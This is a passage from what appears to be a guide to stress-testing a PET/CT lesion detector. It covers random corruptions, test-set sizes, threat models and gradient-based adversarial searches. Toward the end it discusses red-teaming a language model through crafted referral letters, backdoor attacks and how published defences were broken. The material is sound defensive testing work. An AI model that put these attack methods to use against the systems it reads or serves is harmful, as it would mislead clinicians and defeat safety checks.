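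A random seed reproduces the same draws if the software and the order of the steps stay the same. *EAST* (2026), a framework for testing robots in simulation, records the hazard, the type of fault, its exact settings and the seeds for every test. A team should also record the software version and why it chose the distribution.

The record for the lesion detector might contain the following (all values are illustrative):

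| Intervention | Distribution | Severity levels | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer counts | Keep each detected event with a fixed probability | 75%, 50% and 30% of events | One per scan and level |
| PET/CT shift | Random direction, with distances from the hospital's own measurements | Median, 95th percentile and largest recorded distance | One per scan |
| Missing slices | Every starting position equally likely | 1, 5 and 20 slices | One per scan and level |
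| Typos in the letter | The same chance for every word | 1%, 5% and 10% of words | One per letter and level |

An intervention's settings alone may not show how strong it is. *VHU-Net* (2025), for example, simulates uneven brightness in MRI with coefficients drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. A reader can't easily tell from that range how uneven the images become, so the team should also measure and record the effect on the image.

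The team should fix the seeds before the first run. Otherwise, it could keep drawing until the detector happens to do well. If software derives each seed from the scan's identification number, adding a scan later leaves the other draws unchanged. The team should test two versions of the detector on identical draws, which makes small differences easier to see. Using new seeds and new scans for the final test prevents the developer from tuning the detector to known cases. Free software can handle much of this work. For example, Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* presents the company's own toolkit for repeatable tests.

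### Two experiments on medical scans

Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model*, tested a model that outlines head and neck tumours on PET/CT. They trained it on 474 patients and kept 50 for testing. They used TorchIO, an open-source library, to apply six kinds of corruption at three levels to PET and CT separately, which produced 36 altered versions (6 × 3 × 2) of each patient's scan.

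Blur, ghosting (faint repeated copies of the image) and motion lowered the median Dice score by less than 0.05. Spike noise (a pattern of stripes) and bias field (a smooth change in brightness across the image) did much more damage, sometimes erasing the outline of a lymph node tumour completely. Although motion had a small effect on the median, severe motion in the PET image could cause serious errors by creating false spots that looked like diseased lymph nodes.

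Two radiation oncologists then judged whether the outlines were usable. For lymph node tumours, the usable share fell from 73.4% on unaltered scans to 27.9% on scans with the three most harmful corruptions. For primary tumours, it fell only from 79.7% to 77.8%. The comparison used 32 unaltered and 18 altered cases from the 50 patients, so differences between patients may explain part of the drop. Schanne and colleagues also deliberately chose the worst corruptions and describe the results as a lower bound.

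A more basic problem with the 27.9% is that spike noise and bias field are MRI artefacts. *On Sensitivity and Robustness of Normalization Schemes to Input Distribution Shifts* (2023) attributes the first to electrical discharge in the scanner's receiver and the second largely to uneven radio-frequency fields. Neither plays a part in forming a PET/CT image. PET values can be wrong across a region for other reasons, such as a faulty correction for the radiation that tissue absorbs, but those errors would have a different shape. The model clearly has a weakness, but the experiment gives little idea of how often a hospital would encounter it.

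Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, used corruptions that suit their scanner. They tested a model for outlining brain tumours on MRI scans of 271 patients, under these conditions:

| Corruption | Settings |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 of the standard deviation of brain intensity |
| Bias field | Peak change in brightness of 30%, 50% and 80% |
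| Blur | 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 voxels |
| Gamma (contrast) | Exponents of 0.8 and 1.25 |

The worst of these, the 80% bias field, lowered the average Dice score only from 0.900 to 0.882. The model's average uncertainty rose by only about 5%, while its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose by about 25%. When Shet and colleagues trained three copies of the model with different seeds, disagreement between the copies rose by 23% under the strongest bias field and 31% under the strongest blur. If the lesion detector is supposed to warn physicians about poor scans, disagreement between copies may be a better trigger than one model's confidence.

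### How unrealistic noise misleads

The model may cope less well with new hospitals than the mild result on brain scans suggests. On the competition's official validation set, its Dice scores were 0.050 to 0.095 lower than in the developers' own tests, depending on the part of the tumour. Shet and colleagues caution that this drop isn't directly comparable with the one under synthetic changes, because the set-ups differed. Still, the synthetic changes weren't too weak in any simple sense. Even the mildest bias field in the experiment was well above the 10–20% variation in brightness across an image that *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) describes as common in real MRI. On the validation set, the model often missed small, separate tumours, and adding blur or noise to a scan doesn't reproduce differences in disease between patients.

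Added noise can also match the strength of real noise but not its spatial correlation. If testers add independent noise to each voxel of a 100-voxel lesion, averaging over the lesion shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. In a reconstructed PET image, neighbouring voxels tend to be too bright or too dark together. If the lesion contains only four independent patches of noise, averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of only $\sqrt{4} = 2$. For the same noise per voxel, the realistic noise therefore disturbs the lesion's average brightness five times as much. It can also produce blobs that look like lesions. A detector could therefore pass a test with independent Gaussian noise and fail on real low-dose scans.

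Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how well models that label the parts of street scenes performed on 15 synthetic corruptions and on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow and fog. The correlation between the average scores was 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. It was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between synthetic brightness and real night scenes. Scores in real fog correlated more strongly with scores on synthetic frost (0.680) than with scores on synthetic fog.

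These correlations concern differences between models, so even a high correlation would only help a team choose the more robust of two detectors. Both detectors could still fail far more often in a hospital than in the test.

Real defects can replace some synthetic ones. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes a test that inserts real artefacts reserved for that purpose into tissue images. A PET/CT team could do something similar with real streaks from metal implants, as long as the joins don't reveal the alteration.

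### How many cases a failure rate needs

Suppose the detector fails with probability $p$ on each case and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ cases without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the team needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \le \ln(0.05)$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

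$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the result is 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 cases without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956. When $p$ is small, the answer is close to $3/p$, which is the source of the $3/n$ rule for conditions that never appear.

This is the smallest test that can support the claim, but a good detector can easily fail it. A detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure.

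A larger test can allow some failures. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for its size:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{a\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + b\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the highest acceptable failure rate and $p_1$ is the lower rate that the team expects. The values $a$ and $b$ come from the normal distribution. The first depends on the chance the team allows of rejecting a detector that is as good as expected, and the second on the chance it allows of accepting one that fails at the rate $p_0$. For a chance of 5%, either value is 1.645. With $p_0$ at 1 in 1,000, $p_1$ at 1 in 2,000 and both chances at 5%, the team needs about 31,500 cases, over ten times as many as before. Researchers in other fields often allow a 20% chance of the error that $b$ controls, but here that error would mean accepting a detector that fails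 too often.

Few hospitals could supply 31,500 scans with expert markings, so Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulated test cases. This again raises the question of how realistic the simulation is.

### When cases aren't independent

Many altered versions of one scan provide less evidence than scans from the same number of patients. Schanne and colleagues had 36 altered versions of each of 50 patients' scans, or 1,800 in total. If a model had passed on all 1,800, a team that treated them as independent would claim a failure rate below 0.17%. But if all versions of a patient's scan pass or fail together, the team has only 50 independent cases and can claim only that the rate is below 5.8%.

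The truth usually lies in between. If each patient supplies $m$ versions and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of cases is roughly:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative value), the 1,800 scans give about as much information as 97 independent ones, and the bound is 3.0%. More draws per patient would barely help, so the team should look for more patients. The same problem arises with several lesions from one patient or many patients from one hospital.

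Test cases can also share a random draw. For each corruption and level, Shet and colleagues created one random pattern and applied it to all 271 patients. This makes the patients easy to compare. But if the dark side of a bias field happened to fall away from most tumours, the experiment would understate the effect of the corruption. To estimate a failure rate, a team should draw a new pattern for every patient.

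### Why the sampling distribution matters

Even thousands of independent cases can give the wrong answer if they come in the wrong proportions. Wiesbrock imagines a system that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and two testers each try it on 1,000 pictures:

| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
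| Actual proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Both testers judged the pictures correctly, but if the developer had promised 90%, the first would have accepted the system and the second would have rejected it. Both could have reached 90.7% by weighting their results according to the real proportions, since $\frac{3}{7} \times 85\% + \frac{4}{7} \times 95\% = 90.7\%$.

An average over corruptions has the same weakness, since it treats every corruption in the set as equally common. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can be certain how often each one occurs in the real world. Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial test lists mainly because they share this weakness.

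### A probabilistic model of the operational domain

Wiesbrock attaches probabilities to a description of the operational domain to get the proportions right. The team first lists every property that can vary and divides each into classes, such as light, medium and heavy patients. It then looks up how often each class occurs on its own. Finally, it describes how the properties depend on each other, and software calculates the probability of every combination.

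Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients are light and 10% of its scans use the highest dose, but the hospital never gives that dose to light patients (all figures are illustrative). If the two properties were independent, 3% of test cases would combine them. The software has to remove that impossible combination without changing the 30% or the 10%:

| | Highest dose | Lower dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
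| Light patients | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Other patients | 10% | 60% | 70% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The team can specify looser relationships in a similar way, for example by stating that the dose rises with body weight. The software then finds the combination of probabilities that follows this rule as closely as the separate totals allow. A further setting adds scatter around the rule. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram of properties and their conditional probabilities. Software can draw a case like "heavy patient, low dose" from this network and then pick exact values within those classes.

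This way, people only have to supply figures they can find. A full table of conditional probabilities for dozens of properties would be almost impossible to fill in or keep up to date. The team should keep dividing the classes until the detector is about equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class, although Wiesbrock admits this is hardly achievable in practice.

The method grew out of Wiesbrock and Großmann's (2024) *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. Wiesbrock reports that in previous experiments even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection. But his main example, a railway line with signals and crossing roads, is deliberately simple and often uses uniform distributions where real data would be needed. He leaves a thorough trial on an actual AI system and a comparison with conventional methods for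 future work.

A representative sample can also hide a failure in one group. Wiesbrock describes a train system that is allowed to miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the system roughly meets the requirement on average while failing it for people with dark skin. Testers can avoid this by setting the requirement for each group and drawing a separate sample from each. For the lesion detector, testing a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each of four body-weight groups would take four sets of 2,995 cases.

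### Oversampling rare conditions

A condition that affects 1% of scans appears only about 20 times in a representative set of 2,000, too few to measure how the detector handles it. In importance sampling, the team includes such cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. If a condition $x$ has a probability of $p(x)$ in the hospital and $q(x)$ in the test, each of its cases gets the weight:

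$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose arms-down scans with low counts make up 1% of a hospital's scans, and the team makes them half of its test set (illustrative figures throughout):

| | Share in hospital | Share in test | Weight | Cases | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms down, low counts | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 1,000 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Other scans | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1,000 | 5 | 9.9 |
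| Total | 100% | 100% | | 2,000 | 105 | 11.9 |

The unweighted failure rate is 105 in 2,000, or 5.25%. The weighted rate is 11.9 in 2,000, or about 0.6%. The team should report both the weighted rate and the 10% failure rate for the rare condition, which matters a great deal to the patients who have it.

In this example, oversampling improves precision only for the rare condition. With 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 8% to 12%, compared with about 1% to 32% for 20 cases with two failures. The overall estimate becomes slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points instead of 0.17, because most failures in the hospital would come from other scans and the test now contains fewer of those scans. Oversampling improves the overall estimate only when the rare condition causes a large share of all failures.

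The zero-failure formula doesn't apply to a weighted set, because the cases no longer count equally. Wiesbrock also warns that reweighting changes the statistical significance of results. The accuracy of the weights depends on how well the team knows the hospital. If arms-down scans with low counts made up 3% of scans instead of 1%, the overall failure rate would be about 0.8%. Weighting also can't make up for a condition that has no test cases.

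## Designing adversarial interventions

An adversarial search looks for the worst cases that random draws tend to miss. The team has to write its threat model before the search starts.

### The threat model

Mercolli and colleagues divide a threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is the failure that testers try to cause, which is any wrong output in an untargeted search and a particular wrong output in a targeted one. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where testers can see the model's structure and parameters, to black-box access, where they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Capabilities cover the type and size of the permitted changes, including the perturbation budget.

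A team could write two threat models for the lesion detector (all limits are illustrative):

| | Worst ordinary conditions | Tampering with a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The detector misses a marked lesion and gives no warning | The same, for one chosen patient |
| Knowledge | White-box | Black-box |
| Capabilities | Dose from 50% to 100%, rotation up to 5°, PET/CT shift up to 10 mm | Any voxel may change by up to 2% of the average liver value |
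| Limit on realism | The conditions must be able to occur together | Physicians must not notice the change |

Nobody attacks the hospital in the first model, but the testers still use white-box access because it strengthens their search and the developer already has it.

Mercolli and colleagues want the threat model to be part of a medical device's stated scope. With a precise threat model, testers can assess robustness and sometimes calculate it. A hospital can then compare the vendor's assumptions with its own situation. Mercolli and colleagues argue that if the vendor withholds this information, the hospital has to assume the worst possible risk.

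Anyone modelling an attacker should also consider whether the attacker would bother with subtle changes. Someone who can alter a scan on the hospital's server may also be able to delete the detector's marks. For this reason, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023), written by a committee advising the US Air Force, treats ordinary cybersecurity as the first line of defence. But network security doesn't help when an attacker changes the scene instead of the software, for example with camouflage.

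The committee also notes that testers can't cover every attack. In a backdoor attack, someone corrupts the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. The National Academies suggest simulating such an attack and checking whether the system's monitoring detects the failure. A team can use the US standards institute's taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2e2025, as a shared vocabulary of attacks, which *Auto-ART* (2026) describes as authoritative.

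### Searching within a budget

During training, a loss function $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is, and the developer adjusts the model to make the loss small. An adversarial search leaves the model alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $y$ the correct output, $\delta$ the change and $\varepsilon$ the budget.

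The changes a budget permits depend on how the team measures their size. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing 10,000 voxels by 0.01 each gives an $L_2$ norm of 1, and so does changing one voxel by 1. An $L_2$ budget of 1 therefore permits either a faint change across a region or a single bright dot, while an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01 permits only the faint change.

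Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search within such a budget. It repeats three operations:

1. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small increase in each input value.
2. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget, by cutting back any value that has moved too far.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, write the update as follows, with $\alpha$ for the step size and $P$ for the projection:

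$$x_{i+1} = P\left(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(f(x_i), y))\right)$$

Suppose a toy detector looks at only two values, $u$ and $v$, and marks a lesion if its score is above 0.5:

$$s = u + 20(v - 0.45)^2$$

The scan has $u = 0.58$ and $v = 0.40$, so the score is 0.63 and the detector marks the lesion. The team sets a budget of 0.10 per value and a step of 0.04. It wants the detector to miss the lesion, so the loss rises as the score falls. (All figures are illustrative.)

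| Step | Direction for $u$ | Direction for $v$ | $u$ | $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.630 |
| 1 | Down | Up | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.542 |
| 2 | Down | Up | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.518 |
| 3 | Down | Down | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.482 |

The third step would lower $u$ to 0.46, but the budget doesn't allow values below 0.48, so the projection sets it to 0.48. The score is now below 0.5 and the detector misses the lesion.

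The search reversed direction for $v$ in the third step because the second step had overshot 0.45, the value at which $v$ adds nothing to the score. A search that used the whole budget in one step, like the method behind the altered panda, would have ended at $u = 0.48$ and $v = 0.50$, where the score is 0.53, so it would have found no failure. Random changes within the same budget would have caused a miss only about 2% of the time.

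A real scan has millions of values, but software can calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. Testers usually start from a random point inside the budget, and may repeat the search from several points because a single run can get stuck. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many the search needed to converge.

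### Choosing a budget for medical images

Researchers who test classifiers on small photographs often use a budget of 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. That number has no obvious meaning for PET. A team could instead base its budget on how much voxel values differ between two scans of the same patient under the same conditions. As a hypothetical example, if those differences are typically 10% in the liver, a 2% change is well within the normal variation between scans. The team should also test several budgets, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) does on scans that include 524 head and neck PET/CTs.

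*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition that applies to any medical test: the adversarial change must not alter what a human would see.

One study tested a model that locates faint cylinders in CT images of a plastic test object and gives a confidence score from 0 (no cylinder) to 3 (cylinder certainly present). The searches for adversarial changes were white-box and untargeted. A one-step search found changes too small to see that altered the confidence score in up to 75% of images. It caused localisation errors in about 25% of images when the allowed changes were small and 42% when they were moderate. The Carlini-Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that works, succeeded on close to 50% of images for both tasks.

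These percentages don't translate directly into missed lesions. A drop from 3 to 2 counts as a success for the search, even though the model still reports an object. And the images show plastic cylinders, not patients.

Balli and colleagues then trained the model on adversarial examples generated during training. The Carlini-Wagner method's success rate fell to 7% for the confidence score, or 13% when the training also covered localisation, and the model performed its normal tasks as well as before. This is promising, but a weak search can also produce a low success rate.

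### Searching only realistic changes

A search that may alter each voxel separately often produces patterns that no scanner would make. If the team wants to know about ordinary hospital conditions, it can search over the settings of realistic interventions instead. Let $T(x, \theta)$ be the scan $x$ after an intervention with settings $\theta$, such as dose, rotation and contrast, and let $\Theta$ be the permitted ranges:

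$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} L(f(T(x, \theta)), y)$$

With only three settings, the team may not need a gradient. Eleven values for each give $11^3 = 1{,}331$ combinations per scan, which a computer can try one by one. With more settings, the team can start with a coarse grid and search more finely around the worst results.

Separate ranges can still allow impossible combinations, so the search needs the same constraints as the boundary scenarios.

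Random interventions cause another problem. When testers delete PET counts at random, two runs at the same dose give different images. Suppose the detector misses the lesion in 1% of runs whatever the settings. A search over 1,331 combinations would produce about 13 failures, and the team might blame the settings for what was only bad luck. It should rerun each suspicious combination with new random seeds, perhaps 100 times, and report how often the detector fails. For the search itself, Athalye and colleagues recommend averaging the gradient over many random draws instead of following the gradient from one.

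### Adaptive stress testing

Some systems fail only after a sequence of events. A car might brake safely for one pedestrian and hit another who steps out a second later. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can try them all.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches a simulator for the most likely path to a failure. The search accounts for likelihood because otherwise it would usually find an implausible failure, such as an oncoming car that swerves into your lane too late for any control system to prevent the collision.

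At each time step, the search picks a disturbance $x$, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, while the simulator is in state $s$. It receives a reward:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failing, so the search can distinguish a near miss from a safe run. The last line rewards likely disturbances. Adding their log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, so a path with a higher total is more likely. If $R_E$ is large enough, the search looks for a failure first and then for a more likely one.

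In a simulation of the PET/CT clinic, $d$ could be the amount by which the lesion's score stays above 0.5. Suppose the search finds two paths to a missed lesion. In one, staff mistype the weight, with a probability of 0.004. In the other, a low dose (0.05), a late start (0.1) and a shortened scan (0.02) happen independently, with a combined probability of 0.0001. The natural logarithms are −5.5 and −9.2, so the search prefers the typing mistake, which is 40 times as likely. (All figures are illustrative.)

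Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning, a method that improves choices through trial and error. Their version builds a tree of possible sequences, returning often to promising branches while still trying new ones. It only has to set the simulator's random seed at each step and needs no access to the system's internals. Testers can reuse the seeds to replay any failure exactly.

### Results on ACAS X

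ACAS X is an aircraft system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was still developing the system. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

| Test | Encounters searched | Encounters in which the search found a near collision |
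|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| Three aircraft | 100 | 25 |

In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time.

The 18% isn't a failure rate, because Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then steered the aircraft towards one. They judged many of the failures very unlikely in practice, such as those in which pilots manoeuvred against the system's advice during the five seconds before they responded to it. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make such mistakes rarer.

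The search revealed a design weakness in encounters between three aircraft. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then instructed them all to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the search found it unaided, which is good evidence that the method works.

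Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side to find encounters in which only one system failed. They compared a later ACAS X prototype with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. They kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each of 2,700 encounters, or 27,000 in total. They found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and, when they reversed the roles, 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Much larger random simulations also favoured ACAS X, and it became the new standard in 2018.

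After retraining, the lesion detector's developer could use the same idea to look for scans on which the new version misses a lesion that the old one found. Such scans can exist even when the two versions have equal overall scores. Adaptive stress testing is still used, for example on ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

### What a search proves

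If a search finds even one failure, that shows the system can fail within the budget. The team should still save the altered scan in the hospital's file format, load it again and repeat the test, because rounding can undo a small change. The team also needs to check any failure found in a simulator against the real system, since the simulator may be wrong.

If a search finds nothing, there may be no failure, or the search may have been too weak. Lee and colleagues say this about the encounters in which they found no near collision. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a weak search:

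| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One step finds more failures than many steps | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| A black-box search beats a white-box one | Extra knowledge should help, so the gradient is probably misleading |
| An unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success | Any model fails if testers may change the input completely |
| Random sampling finds failures that the search missed | The search has overlooked easy cases |
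| A larger budget doesn't cause more failures | The search isn't using the extra room |

The CT experiment by Balli and colleagues resembles two of these. The one-step search reached 75%, but the more sophisticated method reached only about 50%, even though it minimises the size of the change instead of obeying a fixed limit. The methods restrict changes differently, so the comparison isn't direct, but a stronger search might well succeed against the retrained model more than 7% of the time.

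Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a search was strong. Athalye and colleagues warned that the checks might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) used defences that add random noise inside the network to show that the checks are not sufficient.

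### How published defences failed

The best-known case of weak searches is from 2018, when Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to the search without removing the failures. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the threat models that the developers had chosen. One of the two defences that didn't rely on this effect, a form of adversarial training, kept an accuracy of 47%.

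A developer can obfuscate a gradient by accident. Suppose the lesion detector rounds each PET value to a whole number before analysing it. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded values unchanged, so the calculated gradient is zero and the search doesn't move. The detector looks robust, although a slightly larger change could still make it miss a lesion. Athalye and colleagues solved this by running the system normally but ignoring steps like rounding when calculating the gradient.

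*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that researchers broke 13 more defences in 2020, although the developers had already tried to tailor their tests to each defence. By March 2025, more than thirty peer-reviewed defences had been broken, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now expect an adversarial test to use several different attack methods, check that each has converged, and adapt the attacks to the defence. AutoAttack, a widely used package, meets the first two expectations. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four methods: two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one method that looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and one that needs no gradient. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so testers can't weaken the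 attacks by choosing poor ones.

The extra methods lower measured accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests image classifiers on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 4/255. Eleven of the classifiers were between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of projected gradient descent. One classifier scored higher than another under projected gradient descent (48.4% against 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% against 43.1%), although the second gap is only seven photographs.

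AutoAttack can still fail badly if a defence doesn't fit its assumptions. Yu and colleagues examined a defence that gives every real class an extra "dummy" class. When AutoAttack alters a picture of a cat to push it out of the class "cat", the picture lands in "dummy cat". The software then translates this back to "cat", so the answer is still right. The defence scored 58.61% under AutoAttack, but 29.52% when Yu and colleagues made the attack avoid both classes.

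The same mistake could happen with the lesion detector. If it can return "unreadable", a search that counts every changed output as a success may stop there, even though that output could be the expected behaviour. The search should look for the unacceptable outcome, such as "no lesions found" without a warning.

Defences that clean the input with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, are hard to test because they are random and take a lot of compute to run. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) traces how one such defence's measured accuracy under attack fell from the 70.64% its developers reported to 16.8% in a later evaluation that controlled the randomness. Removing the randomness may assume more knowledge than a real attacker has, so part of the drop could reflect a tougher threat model. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate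 the robustness of such defences, but uses an improved version of it to keep results comparable with those of other defences. A developer preparing a safety case should care more about finding failures than about comparability.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for systems that learn by trial and error, using 432 configurations of one trained attacker. The configurations that worked best against one defence generally weren't the best against another. A team that tuned its attack search on an old version of the detector should therefore tune it again for the new one. The paper also recommends averaging over the worst share of attacks. With 432 attacks and a share of 5%, the result is the average of the worst 22 or so, which depends less on a single lucky attack than the minimum does.

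Robustness to one kind of change is also weak evidence of robustness to others. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which the worst-case result across all attacks was worse than random guessing.

Automation may make thorough testing cheaper. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the descriptions and code of published defences and asked them to break them. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. Another broke 75% of simplified versions written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. These percentages are probably out of date, because the models were from early 2025 and newer ones are much better at programming.

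### Formal verification

Formal verification can prove that no failure exists within a small budget. It calculates limits on the output for all allowed changes at once, instead of testing them individually. In the toy detector, a budget of 0.05 keeps $u$ at 0.53 or more, and the squared term can't be negative, so the score stays at 0.53 or above and the detector marks the lesion whatever the change. With a budget of 0.10, the same reasoning guarantees only 0.48, which can't rule out a failure, and one does exist. Real networks need far more calculation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which tools had to prove a property or find a counterexample before a time limit, with at most six hours for each set of problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong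 one. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Lee and colleagues explain that exhaustive methods struggle with large systems, so users often simplify the system or check only part of it. For a detector that reads millions of voxels, a team might verify a small component, such as the check that rejects low doses. A typical robustness proof also covers only one input, one trained model and one budget, so it doesn't extend to the next patient.

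### Using searches to set operating limits

The results of a search for failures can help a team decide where the operational domain should end. Advai, which sells this kind of testing, describes its own approach in *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study hosted on the UK government's website. The company looks for natural weaknesses that a person could guess, such as trouble with fog or rotated images, and for adversarial ones, where a small unexpected change causes a failure. It then defines operating limits beyond which the system is likely to fail.

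The case study contains no measurements and doesn't describe a particular system, so readers can't judge how well the limits worked. Advai claims that adversarial testing confirms the precise conditions under which a system becomes unreliable, but admits that the testing isn't exhaustive. The admission is more convincing because a search can miss failures on the "safe" side of a limit. Advai also notes that someone inside the organisation has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

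Suppose a search over realistic changes makes the lesion detector miss a lesion on 12 of 200 scans at 60% of the standard dose, on three at 70% and on none at 80%. The team then has good grounds to exclude doses of 70% and below, but weaker grounds to accept 80%. Even with a perfect search, zero failures in 200 scans would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. A stronger search might also find failures at 80%, so the team should run one before it sets the limit.

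### Systems that contain language models

If the detector's developer adds a language model that reads referral letters, someone could write a letter meant to change the model's behaviour. Developers commonly ask a red team to test for this. The National Academies want red teams to have good resources and current knowledge of attacks, and to work closely with the ordinary testers, who can then check for the weaknesses the red team found. Software can also run attacks, and can make many more attempts than people can.

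The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal, such as making the model report the wrong cancer type. Any report of this rate needs to include the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The team should also measure how much a defence disrupts normal use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticises published evaluations for leaving out false alarms, and gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but also blocks 40% of legitimate activity. If ten of 10,000 letters were malicious, that defence would stop nine or ten of them and block about 4,000 harmless ones.

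A fixed test uses the same list of attacks every time. This makes it easy to repeat and useful for comparing versions, but a developer can tune a defence to the list. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes approach based on how the defended system responds. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that most evaluations of AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, have used only fixed tests. *AutoDojo* compared ten defences on five models using an adaptive attacker that could not see inside the system. It found that fixed tests often overstated how well the defences worked, and that many defences either remained insecure or made the system much less useful.

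A team can use both fixed and adaptive tests. It can add every successful adaptive attack to its fixed list, so that it notices if an old weakness returns, and repeat the adaptive test whenever the model or its defences change.

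## Deciding which interventions to include

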